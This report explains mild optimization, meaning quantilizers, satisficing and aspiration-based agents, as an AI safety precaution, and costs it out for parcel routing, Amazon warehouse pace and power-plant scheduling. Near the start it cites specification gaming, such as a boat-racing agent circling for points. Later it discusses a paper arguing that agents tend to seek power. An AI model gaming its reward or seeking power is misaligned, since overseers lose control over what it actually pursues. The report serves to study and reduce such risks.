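# What mild optimization costs where near-optimal solutions matter

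## What mild optimization is and how to count its cost

Mild optimization means deliberately choosing a good option instead of the highest-scoring one. Researchers in AI safety proposed it as a precaution against errors in the score itself. A computer that plans deliveries or schedules power stations ranks its options by a number, such as litres of fuel or pounds spent. This number is a proxy objective, used because it is easier to measure than what people want from the system. The proxy usually agrees with what people want when the options are ordinary, but the two can differ at the extremes, where a strong search tends to end up.

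*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists some well-known cases from machine learning. A program that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners got its highest score by circling in one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Those failures were harmless, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives an example that could do harm in *New paper* (2015), which announced work by its researcher Jessica Taylor. In that example, a system has the task of making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

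Mild optimization sacrifices some performance, though. In grid balancing, logistics or drug trials, the last few percent of performance are often the reason for using an optimizer at all, so giving up part of them is worthwhile only if it avoids enough harm to make up for the loss. Both the performance lost and the harm avoided differ a great deal from field to field.

### Optimizing inside verified bounds

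The main alternative to mild optimization leaves the optimizer at full strength but restricts which decisions it can make. This approach has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of whatever the system controls. It predicts what will follow from the present state and a proposed decision, with ranges or probabilities for the uncertain parts. A safety specification states in the same mathematical terms which outcomes are unacceptable, such as a current above the rating of any power line. A verifier is a program that checks whether a proposed decision meets the specification in every case the model allows, or with at least a stated probability. Decisions that pass lie within verified bounds. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build systems of this kind.

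The verifier's proof depends on the model and the specification. If the model leaves out a way for equipment to fail, the proof does not cover that failure. If the specification omits noise, wear or the effect on a neighbouring network, a decision can pass and still do harm there. Hidden cost is harm of this kind, which neither the objective nor the verified bounds include. Suppose a specification caps the load on a transformer at 100% of its rating, and the cheapest schedule runs it at 99.9% every evening. The schedule passes the check, but the insulation may still age faster than it did under the old operators, who kept the load near 80% out of habit and never wrote down why.

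Optimization can turn a rare hidden cost into a regular one. Suppose 1,000 schedules pass the verifier, but 20 of them have a flaw that would do £500 of damage and that neither the model nor the score registers. Picking a schedule at random would give a flawed one 2% of the time, for an expected hidden cost of £10. If the flaw also makes a schedule look cheaper, as skipped maintenance does, the 20 flawed schedules move to the top of the ranking. The optimizer then picks one of them every time, and the expected hidden cost rises to £500 even though the bounds have not changed.

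Residual danger is the expected hidden cost that remains when a system optimizes fully inside verified bounds. It is £500 here, but it would be about £10 if the flaw were unrelated to the score, and zero if the flaw made schedules look more expensive. So it depends on how the flaw and the score are correlated, which is hard to estimate for a flaw nobody has noticed.

### Three ways of holding back

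A system can hold back by using Taylor's quantilizer, which ranks the options in a base distribution by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution is the spread of options that an ordinary, trusted decision process would produce, such as the current practice of human operators. In the example above, a draw from the top 10% produces a flawed schedule one time in five.

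Satisficing, a term popularized by the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that meets a set threshold and searching no further. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021), in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, study games in which two players with opposite aims move a token around a graph and accumulate costs. They define satisficing as deciding whether one player has a strategy that keeps the total cost below a given threshold whatever the other does, and optimization as finding the best achievable total. They focus mostly on speed. With the usual numerical method, satisficing takes as long as optimizing, but a different method, which works only for some discount factors, solves the satisficing problem in time proportional to the size of the graph. They also point out that a robot that has to finish before its battery runs out does not need the plan that uses the least battery,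 and that insisting on this plan may rule out others that serve its remaining goals better.

A bare threshold is a weak safety measure because it does not determine which acceptable option the system takes, and the highest-scoring option is also acceptable. MIRI notes the objection that a satisficing agent might even build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to satisfice. Ordinary planning software already satisfices in a sense. Its users often let the solver stop at a set optimality gap, meaning it has proved that its solution is within a given percentage of the best possible one. A solver that stops at a 1% gap has still searched hard for a high score, and nothing keeps its answer close to trusted practice.

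*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) combines a threshold with a random draw. The agent first explores every state, including some corrupt states whose reported reward is falsely high. It then picks a state at random from all those whose reported reward reaches the threshold, and stays there. In the simple case, where the agent can remain in any state, the random draw keeps its average shortfall close to zero if corrupt states are a small enough share of the total.

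Adding margin means tightening a limit and then optimizing fully within it. If the cap on the transformer moves from 100% to 90%, the optimizer will run it at 90%. This guards against errors about the load and usually sacrifices little performance, because the rest of the plan can still be fully optimized. It doesn't protect against harms that nobody has set a limit for. A quantilizer doesn't require a list of harms, but it loses performance across the whole decision, including the parts where the score was right.

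### The quantilizer's guarantee

Write D(a) for the probability that the base distribution gives to option a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer gives to it. Rank the options by score and go down the list until the options passed so far add up to a share q of the base's probability. Then:

```
Q(a) = D(a)/q            if a lies above the cut-off
Q(a) = what is left to   if a sits on the cut-off
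       make the total 1
Q(a) = 0                 if a lies below the cut-off
```

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an agent that takes the best option the base could produce. The option on the cut-off gets at most its full share D(a)/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option. A quantilizer with q = 10% can therefore make an option at most ten times as likely as it is under the base.

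To prove the guarantee, let h(a) be the hidden cost of option a. This function can be unknown, but it must never be negative. Let c be the base's expected hidden cost, which is the sum of D(a) · h(a) over all options.

```
expected hidden cost of the quantilizer
   =  Σ Q(a) · h(a)
   ≤  Σ (D(a)/q) · h(a)
   =  (1/q) · Σ D(a) · h(a)
   =  c/q
```

The second line uses the cap on Q(a), and it needs h(a) to be zero or more because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most ten times the base's for a quantilizer that draws from the top 10%, and at most a hundred times for one that draws from the top 1%. In the example with the flawed schedules, the expected harm equals the bound. With c at £10 and q at 10%, the bound is £100, and a one-in-five chance of losing £500 is also an expected loss of £100.

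No other rule gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer while keeping the same guarantee for every possible hidden cost. If a rule gave some option a probability above D(a)/q, an adversary could break the guarantee by putting all the hidden cost on that option. Every option's probability is therefore capped at D(a)/q, and the best rule under that cap assigns each option its maximum probability from the top of the ranking downwards until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. The same reasoning counts against methods that look similar, such as maximizing a weighted sum of an action's score and its resemblance to human choices. Carey shows that when the options form a continuum, any such rule that settles on a single action can do arbitrarily badly, because the base distribution gives that exact action zero probability.

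### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee is useful only if the base's hidden harm is tolerable, because it limits the quantilizer's harm to a multiple of the base's. If current practice is the base and does £10,000 of unnoticed harm per decision, a quantilizer with q = 10% may do £100,000. Choosing the base is also a practical problem, most visibly in parcel delivery. The score must also be reliable for most of the top fraction. If only harmful options score well, any rule that selects on the score will select them. This is more likely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few overestimates are enormous.

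Hidden benefits also weaken the guarantee. A base can have a low average hidden cost because large harms and large benefits cancel out, and a quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey extends the bound to this case. In the terms used here, if hidden benefits can reach g per decision, the bound becomes c/q + g(1 − q)/q. With c = £10, g = £50 and q = 10%, it rises from £100 to £550. If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee.

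The guarantee can become much weaker when decisions are repeated. If the harms of separate decisions add up, the expected hidden cost of n decisions is at most n · c/q. But some harms come from a combination of choices that are each harmless alone. Two independent draws at q = 12.5% can make a particular pair of choices 64 times as likely as it was under the base, whereas one draw over whole pairs would make it at most eight times as likely. For a grid controller that makes 48 decisions a day, one every half hour, even q = 50% can make a particular daily sequence 2^48 (about 281 trillion) times as likely, which leaves the guarantee too weak to be useful.

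One solution is to draw once from a base distribution over complete plans, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) offers another for decision problems with a finite number of states. It assumes that hidden costs enter as a penalty at each step, independent of the penalties at other steps. Under that assumption, it finds the right policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the system. It looks doubtful for wear on equipment, which builds up over many decisions.

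The experimental evidence is thin and somewhat mixed. Carey built three small tasks in which the score departs from the real aim: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The quantilizers learned from recorded human play, with 380 recordings for pinball and 3,835 for the hopper. In all three tasks, the full optimizer reached a high score but did badly at the real aim, and the quantilizers did better. Their usefulness depends on whether they also beat plain imitation, and only the hopper quantilizer with q = 1% did so substantially. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was pinball, the only task for which the theory offers a guarantee, so the results did not match the theory very well. With five training runs per method, some of the differences may be due to chance.

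### When the worst case is bounded

Many engineered systems have a ceiling on the damage a single decision can do. A delivery plan can waste a day's work for a fleet, and it cannot bring down a power grid. Call the ceiling H, so that the hidden cost of every permitted option lies between zero and H. The expected hidden cost of any rule whatever, full optimization included, is then at most H. The quantilizer's bound of c/q improves on this only if c/q is smaller than H, or equivalently:

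```
q > c/H
```

With c = £10 and H = £500, q must exceed 2%. The flawed schedules make up 2% of the base and rank at the top, so a draw from the top 2% always selects a flawed schedule and is as bad as full optimization. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, describes q as something users can set according to their tolerance for risk, but in a bounded domain only some values of q offer any provable protection.

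With H = £50 million and the same c, the threshold falls to one in five million. The table gives the guarantee for several fractions, all with c = £10.

| Fraction q | Bound c/q | Better than H = £500? | Better than H = £50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £20 | yes | yes |
| 10% | £100 | yes | yes |
| 2% | £500 | no | yes |
| 0.1% | £10,000 | no | yes |
| 0.00002% | £50 million | no | no |

Where disasters are possible, a draw from the top 0.1% would keep nearly all the performance and cut the worst case from £50 million to £10,000, but this depends on c being £10, which is hard to establish. For c to be £10, the base must cause a £50 million disaster in no more than one decision in five million. If the operators have never had a disaster, they would need a record of about 15 million decisions, or more than 850 years of half-hourly decisions, to be 95% confident from that record alone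 that the rate is so low. If the true rate were one in 50,000, c would be at least £1,000 and every bound in the table at least a hundred times as large. Engineering knowledge can narrow the range of plausible rates in a way that the record alone cannot.

The result also shows how the two approaches interact. Better verified bounds lower H, because they exclude the worst options. With c held fixed, a lower H raises c/H, so the quantilizer has to draw from a larger and more mediocre fraction before it promises anything new. (Better bounds may lower c too, if the base used to include the excluded options.)

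Carey's theorem about bounded losses sounds similar but covers a different situation, in which hidden losses are bounded but hidden gains may not be. The best guarantee then comes from either full optimization or pure imitation, never from a quantilizer in between. The q > c/H condition applies when hidden costs are bounded and there are no hidden gains.

### Weighing the loss against the harm

Even when the quantilizer's cost bound is below H, full optimization may guarantee more value. Suppose the base produces schedules with values spread evenly from £0 to £2,000, and c is £10. A draw from the top fraction q is worth £2,000 × (1 − q/2) on average, and subtracting the bound £10/q gives the guaranteed value. This is highest at q = 10%, where it is £1,900 − £100 = £1,800. Full optimization has a guaranteed value of £2,000 − H. If H is £500, this is £1,500, so the quantilizer is better. If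 H is £150, it is £1,850, so full optimization is better, even though q is still above c/H.

This comparison favours the quantilizer by assuming that the base would at least occasionally produce the best schedule. In fields where people pay for the last few percent, the solver's plan is often better than anything the operators would draw up. If the solver's plan were worth £2,300, full optimization with H at £500 would also net £1,800, and the quantilizer would have no advantage.

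When there is some evidence about what tends to happen, worst cases are a poor guide, and the comparison should use expected amounts. Mild optimization is worth choosing when the performance lost by holding back is smaller than both the expected harm avoided and the loss from getting the same protection through margin or monitoring. The expected harm avoided is the residual danger minus any expected hidden harm that remains after holding back.

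Suppose a system's decisions cost £100,000 a day and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing £1 million in hidden damage. The expected loss from this residual risk is £1,000 a day. A form of mild optimization that raises costs by 2% adds £2,000 a day, so it cannot pay for itself however well it works. A gentler version that raises costs by 0.5% and removes four fifths of the risk costs £500 a day and saves £800. That is better than doing nothing, but a margin on one overloaded component would save the same £800 for £200. No precaution can save more than the expected loss, so there is little to gain from any of them when that loss is small.

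These totals don't show how the gains and losses are distributed. A firm that optimizes mildly bears the loss itself or passes it on to its customers, while the harm it avoids might have fallen on neighbours or patients. A precaution can therefore benefit people overall but leave the only party able to adopt it worse off.

### Whether an agent may maximize at all

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, who develop agents that do not maximize, would not start from such a comparison. They hold that an advanced general agent must not maximize any objective over states of the world. They argue that nobody can specify human welfare precisely, that a powerful agent maximizing anything less than an almost perfect specification could produce very bad outcomes, and that it is unclear whether anyone can keep advanced agents from becoming powerful. They want programmers to write the decision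 rule by hand and keep it separate from the learned model of the world, so that no training process can turn it into a maximizer.

In their aspiration-based designs, the user gives the agent a target value, the aspiration, and the agent has to make the expected result equal to it. The agent first works out the highest and lowest expected results it could achieve from each state. If the target lies between them, the agent looks for one action with an expected result at or below the target and another with an expected result at or above it. It then chooses randomly between the two, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. After each step, it adjusts the target to the new situation and repeats the procedure.

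They illustrate this with an agent that can buy one or two packs of three apples and has a target of four apples on average. It buys two packs with probability one third and one pack otherwise. A satisficer with the target "at least four" could buy two packs every time, and in a larger problem it would be free to maximize. The exact target prevents this. Many policies can also meet the exact target, whereas a maximization goal usually leaves only one, and the designers want to use this freedom to favour policies that change little in the world or behave predictably.

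Heitzig and colleagues point out that a target alone does not make an agent safe. An agent told to restore the average global temperature could randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the expected temperature is correct. The protection has to come from which two actions the agent chooses between. The proof that the agent meets its target also assumes that its world model predicts correctly, as verified bounds do.

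Giving up maximization may also fail to remove the danger that most worries advocates of mild optimization, an agent that gathers power because power helps with almost any goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that this tendency does not require optimality. In the paper's Pac-Man example, going left leads to only one outcome, death by a ghost, while going right keeps several outcomes open. When changing an agent's parameters can redirect it towards different outcomes, most parameter settings will send it right because more outcomes lie there. Critics of non-maximizing designs similarly argue that a very competent agent whose goals conflict with ours is dangerous whether or not it maximizes.

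The opposite starting position is to optimize fully inside verified bounds. Its supporters can say that anyone who can name a harm should write it into the specification, and that choosing at random among options that all passed the check sacrifices performance for no benefit. This argument is persuasive for a scheduler that can only switch known machines on and off, where the list of possible harms is short and H is fairly well known. It is much less persuasive for a general agent that can act in ways its designers did not think of, because the people who wrote the specification did not think of them either. Heitzig and colleagues direct their rule at the general agent. That rule alone does not settle what a power company should do with its scheduling software, where the two sides could agree on the method and still disagree about the size of H.

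## Parcel delivery: routes, warehouses and thin margins

A van driver has to visit each address on a list once and then return to the depot. Finding the shortest tour that does this is the travelling salesman problem. It is a good test of how much performance a quantilizer loses, because a tour's length is easy to calculate and the best tour is many times shorter than an average one.

### Why the base distribution decides the cost

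If 1,000 stops are scattered at random over a square with sides one unit long, two stops are about 0.521 units apart on average, so a tour that visits them in random order is about 521 units long. The lengths of random tours of the same stops have a standard deviation of only about 7 units. The shortest tour is far shorter. For a large number of stops n, its length approaches 0.7124 × √n, which gives 22.5 units for 1,000 stops, and the edges of the square raise this to about 23.

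A quantilizer with random tours as its base would draw from the shortest fraction q of them. Tour lengths roughly follow a bell curve, so the shortest 1% have an average length of 503 units, about 2.67 standard deviations below the mean. Tours that long are useless to a delivery firm, because the best tour is 22 times shorter. Drawing from the shortest one in a million reduces the average only to about 487 units, and it raises the bound on hidden harm to a million times the base's hidden harm.

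The same calculation gives a very different result if the base is a competent heuristic, meaning a quick method that finds good tours without proving they are the best. Suppose its tours are on average 5% longer than the shortest one, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

| Fraction q | Average length, random tours as base | Average excess over the shortest tour, heuristic as base |
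|---|---|---|
| 100% | 521 | 5.0% |
| 50% | 516 | 4.4% |
| 10% | 509 | 3.8% |
| 1% | 503 | 3.1% |

When the heuristic generates the base distribution, lowering q from 50% to 1% shortens the tour by 1.3 percentage points. Using the heuristic's tours instead of random ones as the base shortens it by about 95% at every value of q. Tour length therefore depends much more on the base distribution than on q.

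Lowering q to recover the remaining few percent greatly weakens the limit on hidden harm. To average 2% above the shortest tour, the quantilizer would have to draw from about the top one in 40,000 tours, assuming the bell curve holds that far out. The bound on hidden harm would then be 40,000 times the base's, which offers little protection. A firm that needs the last 2% has to find a better base or give up on quantilizing.

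A base that produces short tours may also be unsafe. The heuristic searches for short tours, so it may already favour hidden flaws that shorten them, such as repeated turns across oncoming traffic. Nobody knows how much hidden harm these tours would cause if they have never been driven, so a guarantee based on them means little. Routes that drivers have used for years have a record of accidents, complaints and late parcels. They make a better base if they are also reasonably short and vary enough from day to day for a draw to be better than average.

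### What ORION saved

*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes ORION, software that gives each of UPS's 55,000 US drivers an order of stops every working day. Holland, Levis and their colleagues all worked at UPS, though they say a finance group with no stake in the project verified the benefits. ORION cost $295 million to develop and deploy, and had saved $320 million by the end of 2015. They projected that at full deployment it would save 100 million miles of driving and $300–400 million a year.

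That is about seven miles and $22–29 per driver per day, on a round of 140–160 stops, when spread over 55,000 drivers and 250 working days. The projected savings equal 0.5–0.7% of UPS's 2015 revenue of $58 billion, but 6–8% of its net profit of $4.8 billion (before any tax on the savings). Small routing improvements are therefore worth a lot to UPS, even though customers would hardly notice them in the price of a parcel.

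Some of the gains from planning did not need an optimizer. By 2011, UPS estimated that an earlier set of systems had cut annual driving by 85 million miles. Those systems computerized the planning and showed loaders which shelf to put each parcel on, but drivers still roughly followed the traditional order of stops.

The optimality gap is largely no longer the obstacle for a single van. In 2006, researchers used the Concorde solver to prove that a tour through 85,900 points was the shortest possible, and a van makes fewer than 200 stops. New heuristics, including those that AI systems write, cannot shorten an optimal tour, but they can still help with speed and with harder problems, such as dividing parcels among a whole fleet when many customers have delivery windows.

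Routes must be computed quickly because UPS knows the full list of stops only when the van is loaded, and the driver leaves immediately afterwards. One unproductive minute per driver per day would cost the company $15 million a year. Holland and colleagues found exact methods too slow, so they built a heuristic, and they concede that it misses things a person would easily notice. Some drivers still do better than ORION, but on average its changes to the usual route are better than the drivers'.

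### Staying close to the drivers' route

The first version of ORION was close to pure optimization. It searched for a low-cost route that met every delivery window, and laboratory tests suggested it would save money. A team then followed its routes in a car for several months and concluded that UPS drivers could not use them. Management halted the tests and gave the project 12 months to prove itself or close.

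Some problems came from bad maps, which put customers in the wrong place or gave the wrong travel times. Others came from things the objective left out. The routes changed from day to day and ignored how the van was loaded, so drivers would have spent longer searching for parcels. The program scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when those customers expected the driver to collect parcels. The drivers' usual pattern also had advantages the program could not account for, such as keeping them away from a school when the children came out.

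UPS already had something close to a base distribution. Its industrial engineers had drawn up a "base route" for each small area, a continuous path through all the streets, and drivers had learned to follow it roughly and adjust it to the day's parcels. For the second version, the developers used past deliveries to work out the range of positions that each customer usually had in the order of stops. They then made ORION pay for leaving that range. In simplified form, it minimizes:

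```
cost of driving, serving customers and waiting
 + Σ a(i) · (time late at customer i)
 + Σ b(i) · (places before customer i's usual range)
 + Σ c(i) · (places after customer i's usual range)
```

If a customer usually comes between third and tenth and a cheaper route would put them fourteenth, ORION adds four times c(i) to the cost of that route and uses it only if the other savings are larger than this penalty. Planners can change the ranges, and in the Christmas season, when the vans are full, the route may have to follow the base route closely. The developers also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, which they thought likely to cause accidents.

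This is still full optimization, applied to a better objective. ORION does not choose routes at random, and Carey showed that weighted sums like the one it uses lack a quantilizer's guarantee. The program could still find an odd route that keeps every customer near their usual position but does harm in some other way. That seems an acceptable risk for UPS, because the problems it found were frequent and easy to discover. A test drive reveals a badly loaded van within a day, but it would be much less likely to reveal that a route slightly raises the chance of a fatal crash.

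In ORION, a planner can also add a time buffer on congested routes, which makes the planned delivery windows tighter than the real ones. Any loss of efficiency is limited to the routes that need the buffer.

The developers' first version should have scored better than one that had to respect the base route, but it saved nothing in real vans because nobody could use it. A 3.8% loss on the score from staying near trusted practice may therefore be a smaller loss on real routes, or even a gain, when the score leaves out much of what makes a route work.

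### Learning from experienced drivers

Amazon had a similar problem with drivers who left the routes its software had planned. In 2021, it and MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics ran the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, which gave researchers a set of routes that experienced drivers had taken. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023), which uses the data, gives the usual explanation for the departures: expert drivers know things about their areas that are hard to model, and they choose routes that are more convenient under real conditions.

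According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), 229 teams entered the challenge and 48 qualified for the final round. Each program had to predict the order in which a driver had visited the stops, rather than find the shortest route, and was scored on how far its prediction differed from the driver's actual sequence. The final test used 3,072 routes that the teams had not seen.

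In this report's terms, the teams were modeling a base distribution. A quantilizer could draw whole routes, rather than one stop at a time, from the cheapest tenth of those such a model generates. The challenge did not test this sampling step, so it gives no direct evidence of how much a routing quantilizer would lose.

The score gave some indication of what set the drivers' sequences apart. Amazon divides delivery areas into zones, and *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023) found that the order of the zones mattered most. A prediction with the zones in the right order but the stops shuffled within each zone scored only about 0.02, where zero is a perfect match. So a planner might take the order of zones from drivers and let a solver shorten the path within each one. That would sacrifice less than quantilizing the whole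 route, but it would protect only against harms that come from the order of the zones. The low score also depends on how the organizers measured similarity, and a driver might well object to a shuffled zone.

The drivers' routes are not a fully independent base, because they combine the drivers' judgement with the output of Amazon's software. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) points out that the drivers adjusted routes that the software had already computed, and Amazon did not release those original routes. If the software had a flaw that drivers failed to notice, a model of their routes would reproduce it, and a quantilizer could make it more common.

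Critics also objected that the challenge left out cost. In an example from *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024), the driver's route took 177 minutes of travel, and a solver found a similar route, also organized by zones, that took 174.5 minutes, or 1.4% less. One route can't establish an average, but this example suggests that a planner can sometimes recover part of the loss without moving far from what drivers do.

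### Pace and injuries in Amazon's warehouses

The carrier bears most of the hidden costs of a bad route, so it has a reason to find them. In a warehouse, the company gains from a faster pace, while workers bear much of any resulting harm. Amazon and its critics disagree about whether the pace in the company's warehouses injures people.

In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* after an 18-month investigation. The report draws on 135 interviews with workers and 285 documents that Amazon supplied. The staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also described a system that ranks workers by speed in some jobs and automatically sends disciplinary notices to the slowest 5%.

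The most relevant evidence comes from Project Soteria, an internal study Amazon began in 2020 after its injury rates fell 40% below their 2019 level early in the pandemic. Amazon had then paused discipline for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid leave. The Soteria team examined 42 variables in data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and linked faster work to a higher risk of injury. It also estimated that 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. The team asked to keep the pause on discipline and to test more flexible leave, but senior managers declined because they worried about productivity and late deliveries.

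The team then turned to a different problem, finding the highest work rate that kept the likelihood of injury below a set threshold. It calculated that workers who pick items from shelves in robotic warehouses could go 21% faster, from 282 to 341 items an hour, without more injuries. That would have required full staffing, over 600% more unpaid time off and many more disciplinary notices. The committee's staff saw no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan, but it shows what can happen when a limit on harm replaces the aim of reducing it. Extra leave and staff make the work safer, but the optimization converts the improvement into a faster pace, so the number of injuries stays the same.

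A second internal study, Project Elderwand, set a safe upper limit of 1,940 picks per worker in a ten-hour shift, when the average was 2,398. Keeping to the limit would mean 19% fewer picks per worker, so the same volume would need about 24% more picking hours, which is far more than the last few percent of performance.

The benefit is less clear than the cost. According to the committee's staff, Elderwand estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders, such as strained backs, by 19.1%. It also found that every additional 100 picks in a shift raised the risk of injury by 0.7–0.9%. At that rate, 458 fewer picks would lower the risk by about 3–4%. The two estimates may refer to different injuries, but anyone deciding whether to slow the work would need to know which is right.

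Amazon also tested job rotation in a 2021 pilot at a warehouse in Washington state. Workers who moved from picking to another job for at least a quarter of their shift had 50% fewer musculoskeletal disorders. The average rate first fell from 300 to 260 picks an hour, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start. If these results held elsewhere, rotation would be a better precaution than a cap on picks. But the pilot covered only one site for about three months, and the staff found no evidence that Amazon made the programme permanent.

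Amazon later asked Core AI, a group of its economists, engineers and scientists, to check the work on pace. They disputed that faster work caused injuries, and found that faster workers had lower injury rates. They suggested that some people were both slower and more prone to injury. They acknowledged in their report that they could not follow individual workers over time, so some slow workers may have been slow because they were already hurt. They also had no data on the rates managers expected. The Soteria results have weaknesses too, since the pandemic changed many things at once and workers with unlimited leave may have reported fewer injuries.

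In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon said it had never used Soteria and that its economists had found the study flawed. It argued that if speed caused injuries, they should have risen as deliveries became faster. Instead, its US rate of recordable injuries, those that need more than first aid, fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and its rate of injuries that led to lost working time fell by 75%. Amazon said faster delivery came from keeping goods closer to customers, and that it had piloted Elderwand's forced breaks and found them ineffective.

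These figures are good evidence that a delivery network can become faster and safer at the same time. They don't settle whether a picker doing the same job at a higher rate runs a higher risk, because Amazon was also changing its buildings, equipment and training. The company's strongest support on that question is a ruling by a Washington state judge, who vacated safety citations against it after hearing six weeks of testimony. By Amazon's account, the judge ruled that the state had not established the pace of work was hazardous, and the decision was upheld on appeal.

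The two sides also compare Amazon with different groups. Amazon prefers to be compared with warehouse employers that have at least 1,000 workers, and says its warehouses in that comparison average 1,400. But Amazon itself accounts for 79% of the employment and 86% of the injuries in that group, according to *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down* (Fanger, 2024). Those shares imply that its injury rate per worker is about 1.6 times that of the other large warehouses.

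Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran found more mixed results when they compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses, partly using records from 2016 to 2019. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), the robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, and the researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase. A measure that counted only severe injuries would have shown a clear success. Because the study compared different sites, it does not prove that the robots caused either difference.

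Regulators have also pressed Amazon on how it sets the pace of work. California fined the company $5.9 million under its warehouse quota law before the Senate report appeared, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (2024). In a letter of 3 November 2026, New York's state labour department told unions and other groups that it had begun investigating Amazon's large warehouse on Staten Island. Irizarry Aponte's *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* reports complaints that the company had not given workers their productivity quotas in writing or carried out required ergonomic evaluations. Amazon says it complies with the law and does not use fixed quotas.

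Amazon says that its recordable injury rate in US warehousing was 39% lower in 2025 than in 2019, and that its rate for injuries that made workers miss work was 79% lower but had not improved in the last year. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, calculated that the serious injury rate in Amazon's US warehouses was still nearly double the rate elsewhere in the industry in 2024.

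A quantilizer would add little here. People have already identified the suspected harm and can measure the pace, so they can lower a limit or rotate jobs. They are still unsure how much each change would help and who would pay for it.

### Two percent of costs, half the profit

A carrier with revenue of 100 and costs of 96 makes a profit of 4. If its costs rise by 2% to 97.92, its profit falls to 2.08, a drop of 48%. In general, the percentage fall in profit equals the percentage rise in costs multiplied by the ratio of costs to profit. That ratio is 24 here, so even a 0.5% rise in costs would cut profit by 12%.

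Longer routes raise only some of a carrier's costs. If driving accounts for a quarter of total costs, a tour 3.8% longer than the best, the average for the top tenth of the heuristic's tours, would raise total costs by just under 1% and reduce profit by about 23%. To make up for this, the longer tour would have to avoid hidden harm worth almost 1% of the firm's costs. That seems unlikely for ordinary routing, especially when test drives and penalties for specific hazards cost much less. UPS stayed close to its drivers' routes because they worked better, and the carrier might still do so for the same reason.

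Slower picking could be about as expensive. If pickers' wages were 5% of a firm's costs, the 24% more hours needed under Elderwand's limit would raise total costs by about 1.2% and take 28% of the profit. The firm would recover some of that through fewer absences and lower compensation claims, but workers bear much of the remaining cost of an injury. A limit could therefore benefit the firm and its workers overall but still leave the firm worse off.

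Competition makes the difference larger. The carrier whose costs rose by 2% could restore its profit by raising prices by 1.9%, or 19 cents on a $10 parcel. If all its rivals had the same extra costs, customers would probably pay most of the increase. If it raised prices alone, it would risk losing business to firms that had not slowed down. A rule covering every warehouse in a state removes part of that disadvantage, but a law that only makes employers disclose their quotas still lets them set a high pace.

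Federal penalties add little to the incentive. When the Senate staff wrote their report, the maximum was just over $16,000 for each serious violation, and the proposed penalties for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years totaled less than $300,000.

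## Scheduling power plants a day ahead and planning new ones

Every day, the operator of a regional power grid decides which power stations will run in each hour of the next day. Engineers call this problem unit commitment, where a unit is a single generator. The operator can't just choose the cheapest plants hour by hour, because a large steam plant costs money to start, may need hours to do so, and has to produce a minimum amount of power once it is running.

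Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (2008), formulate the problem for 276 generators in New England over 24 hours. The solver minimizes total cost:

```
Σ over plants i and hours t of
   MC(i) · q(i,t)  +  N(i) · u(i,t)  +  SU(i) · s(i,t)
```

Here q is the plant's output in that hour, MC is its cost per megawatt-hour (MWh), N is the hourly cost of keeping the plant on, regardless of output, and SU is the cost of a start. u equals 1 if the plant is on and 0 if it is off, and s equals 1 in an hour when the plant starts. In every hour, the plants' total output must equal forecast demand. Each plant must stay between its minimum and maximum output, change its output no faster than its equipment allows, and stay on or off for a minimum time after each switch. The running plants must also have enough spare capacity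 to meet demand a set percentage above the forecast. The solver optimizes fully subject to this reserve margin.

The on/off choices make the problem hard. *Solver Choice in the SEM*, a presentation by the Irish market operator SEMO, counts 16 possible schedules for one generator over four periods and 16 × 16 for two generators. For 276 generators over 24 hours, there are 2^6,624 possible schedules, a number with almost 2,000 digits. Most of these schedules break a constraint, but no computer could check them one by one.

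A branch-and-bound solver avoids checking them all. It first allows plants to be partly on, say 40%, which makes the problem much easier to solve. The cost of that solution is a lower bound on the cost of any real schedule, because the easier problem also allows every real schedule. The solver then adds constraints that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any real schedule. If some plants are still partly on, it picks one and splits the problem into two branches, one with the plant on and one with it off. Each branch has its own lower bound, and the solver discards any branch whose bound exceeds the cost of the best complete schedule found so far.

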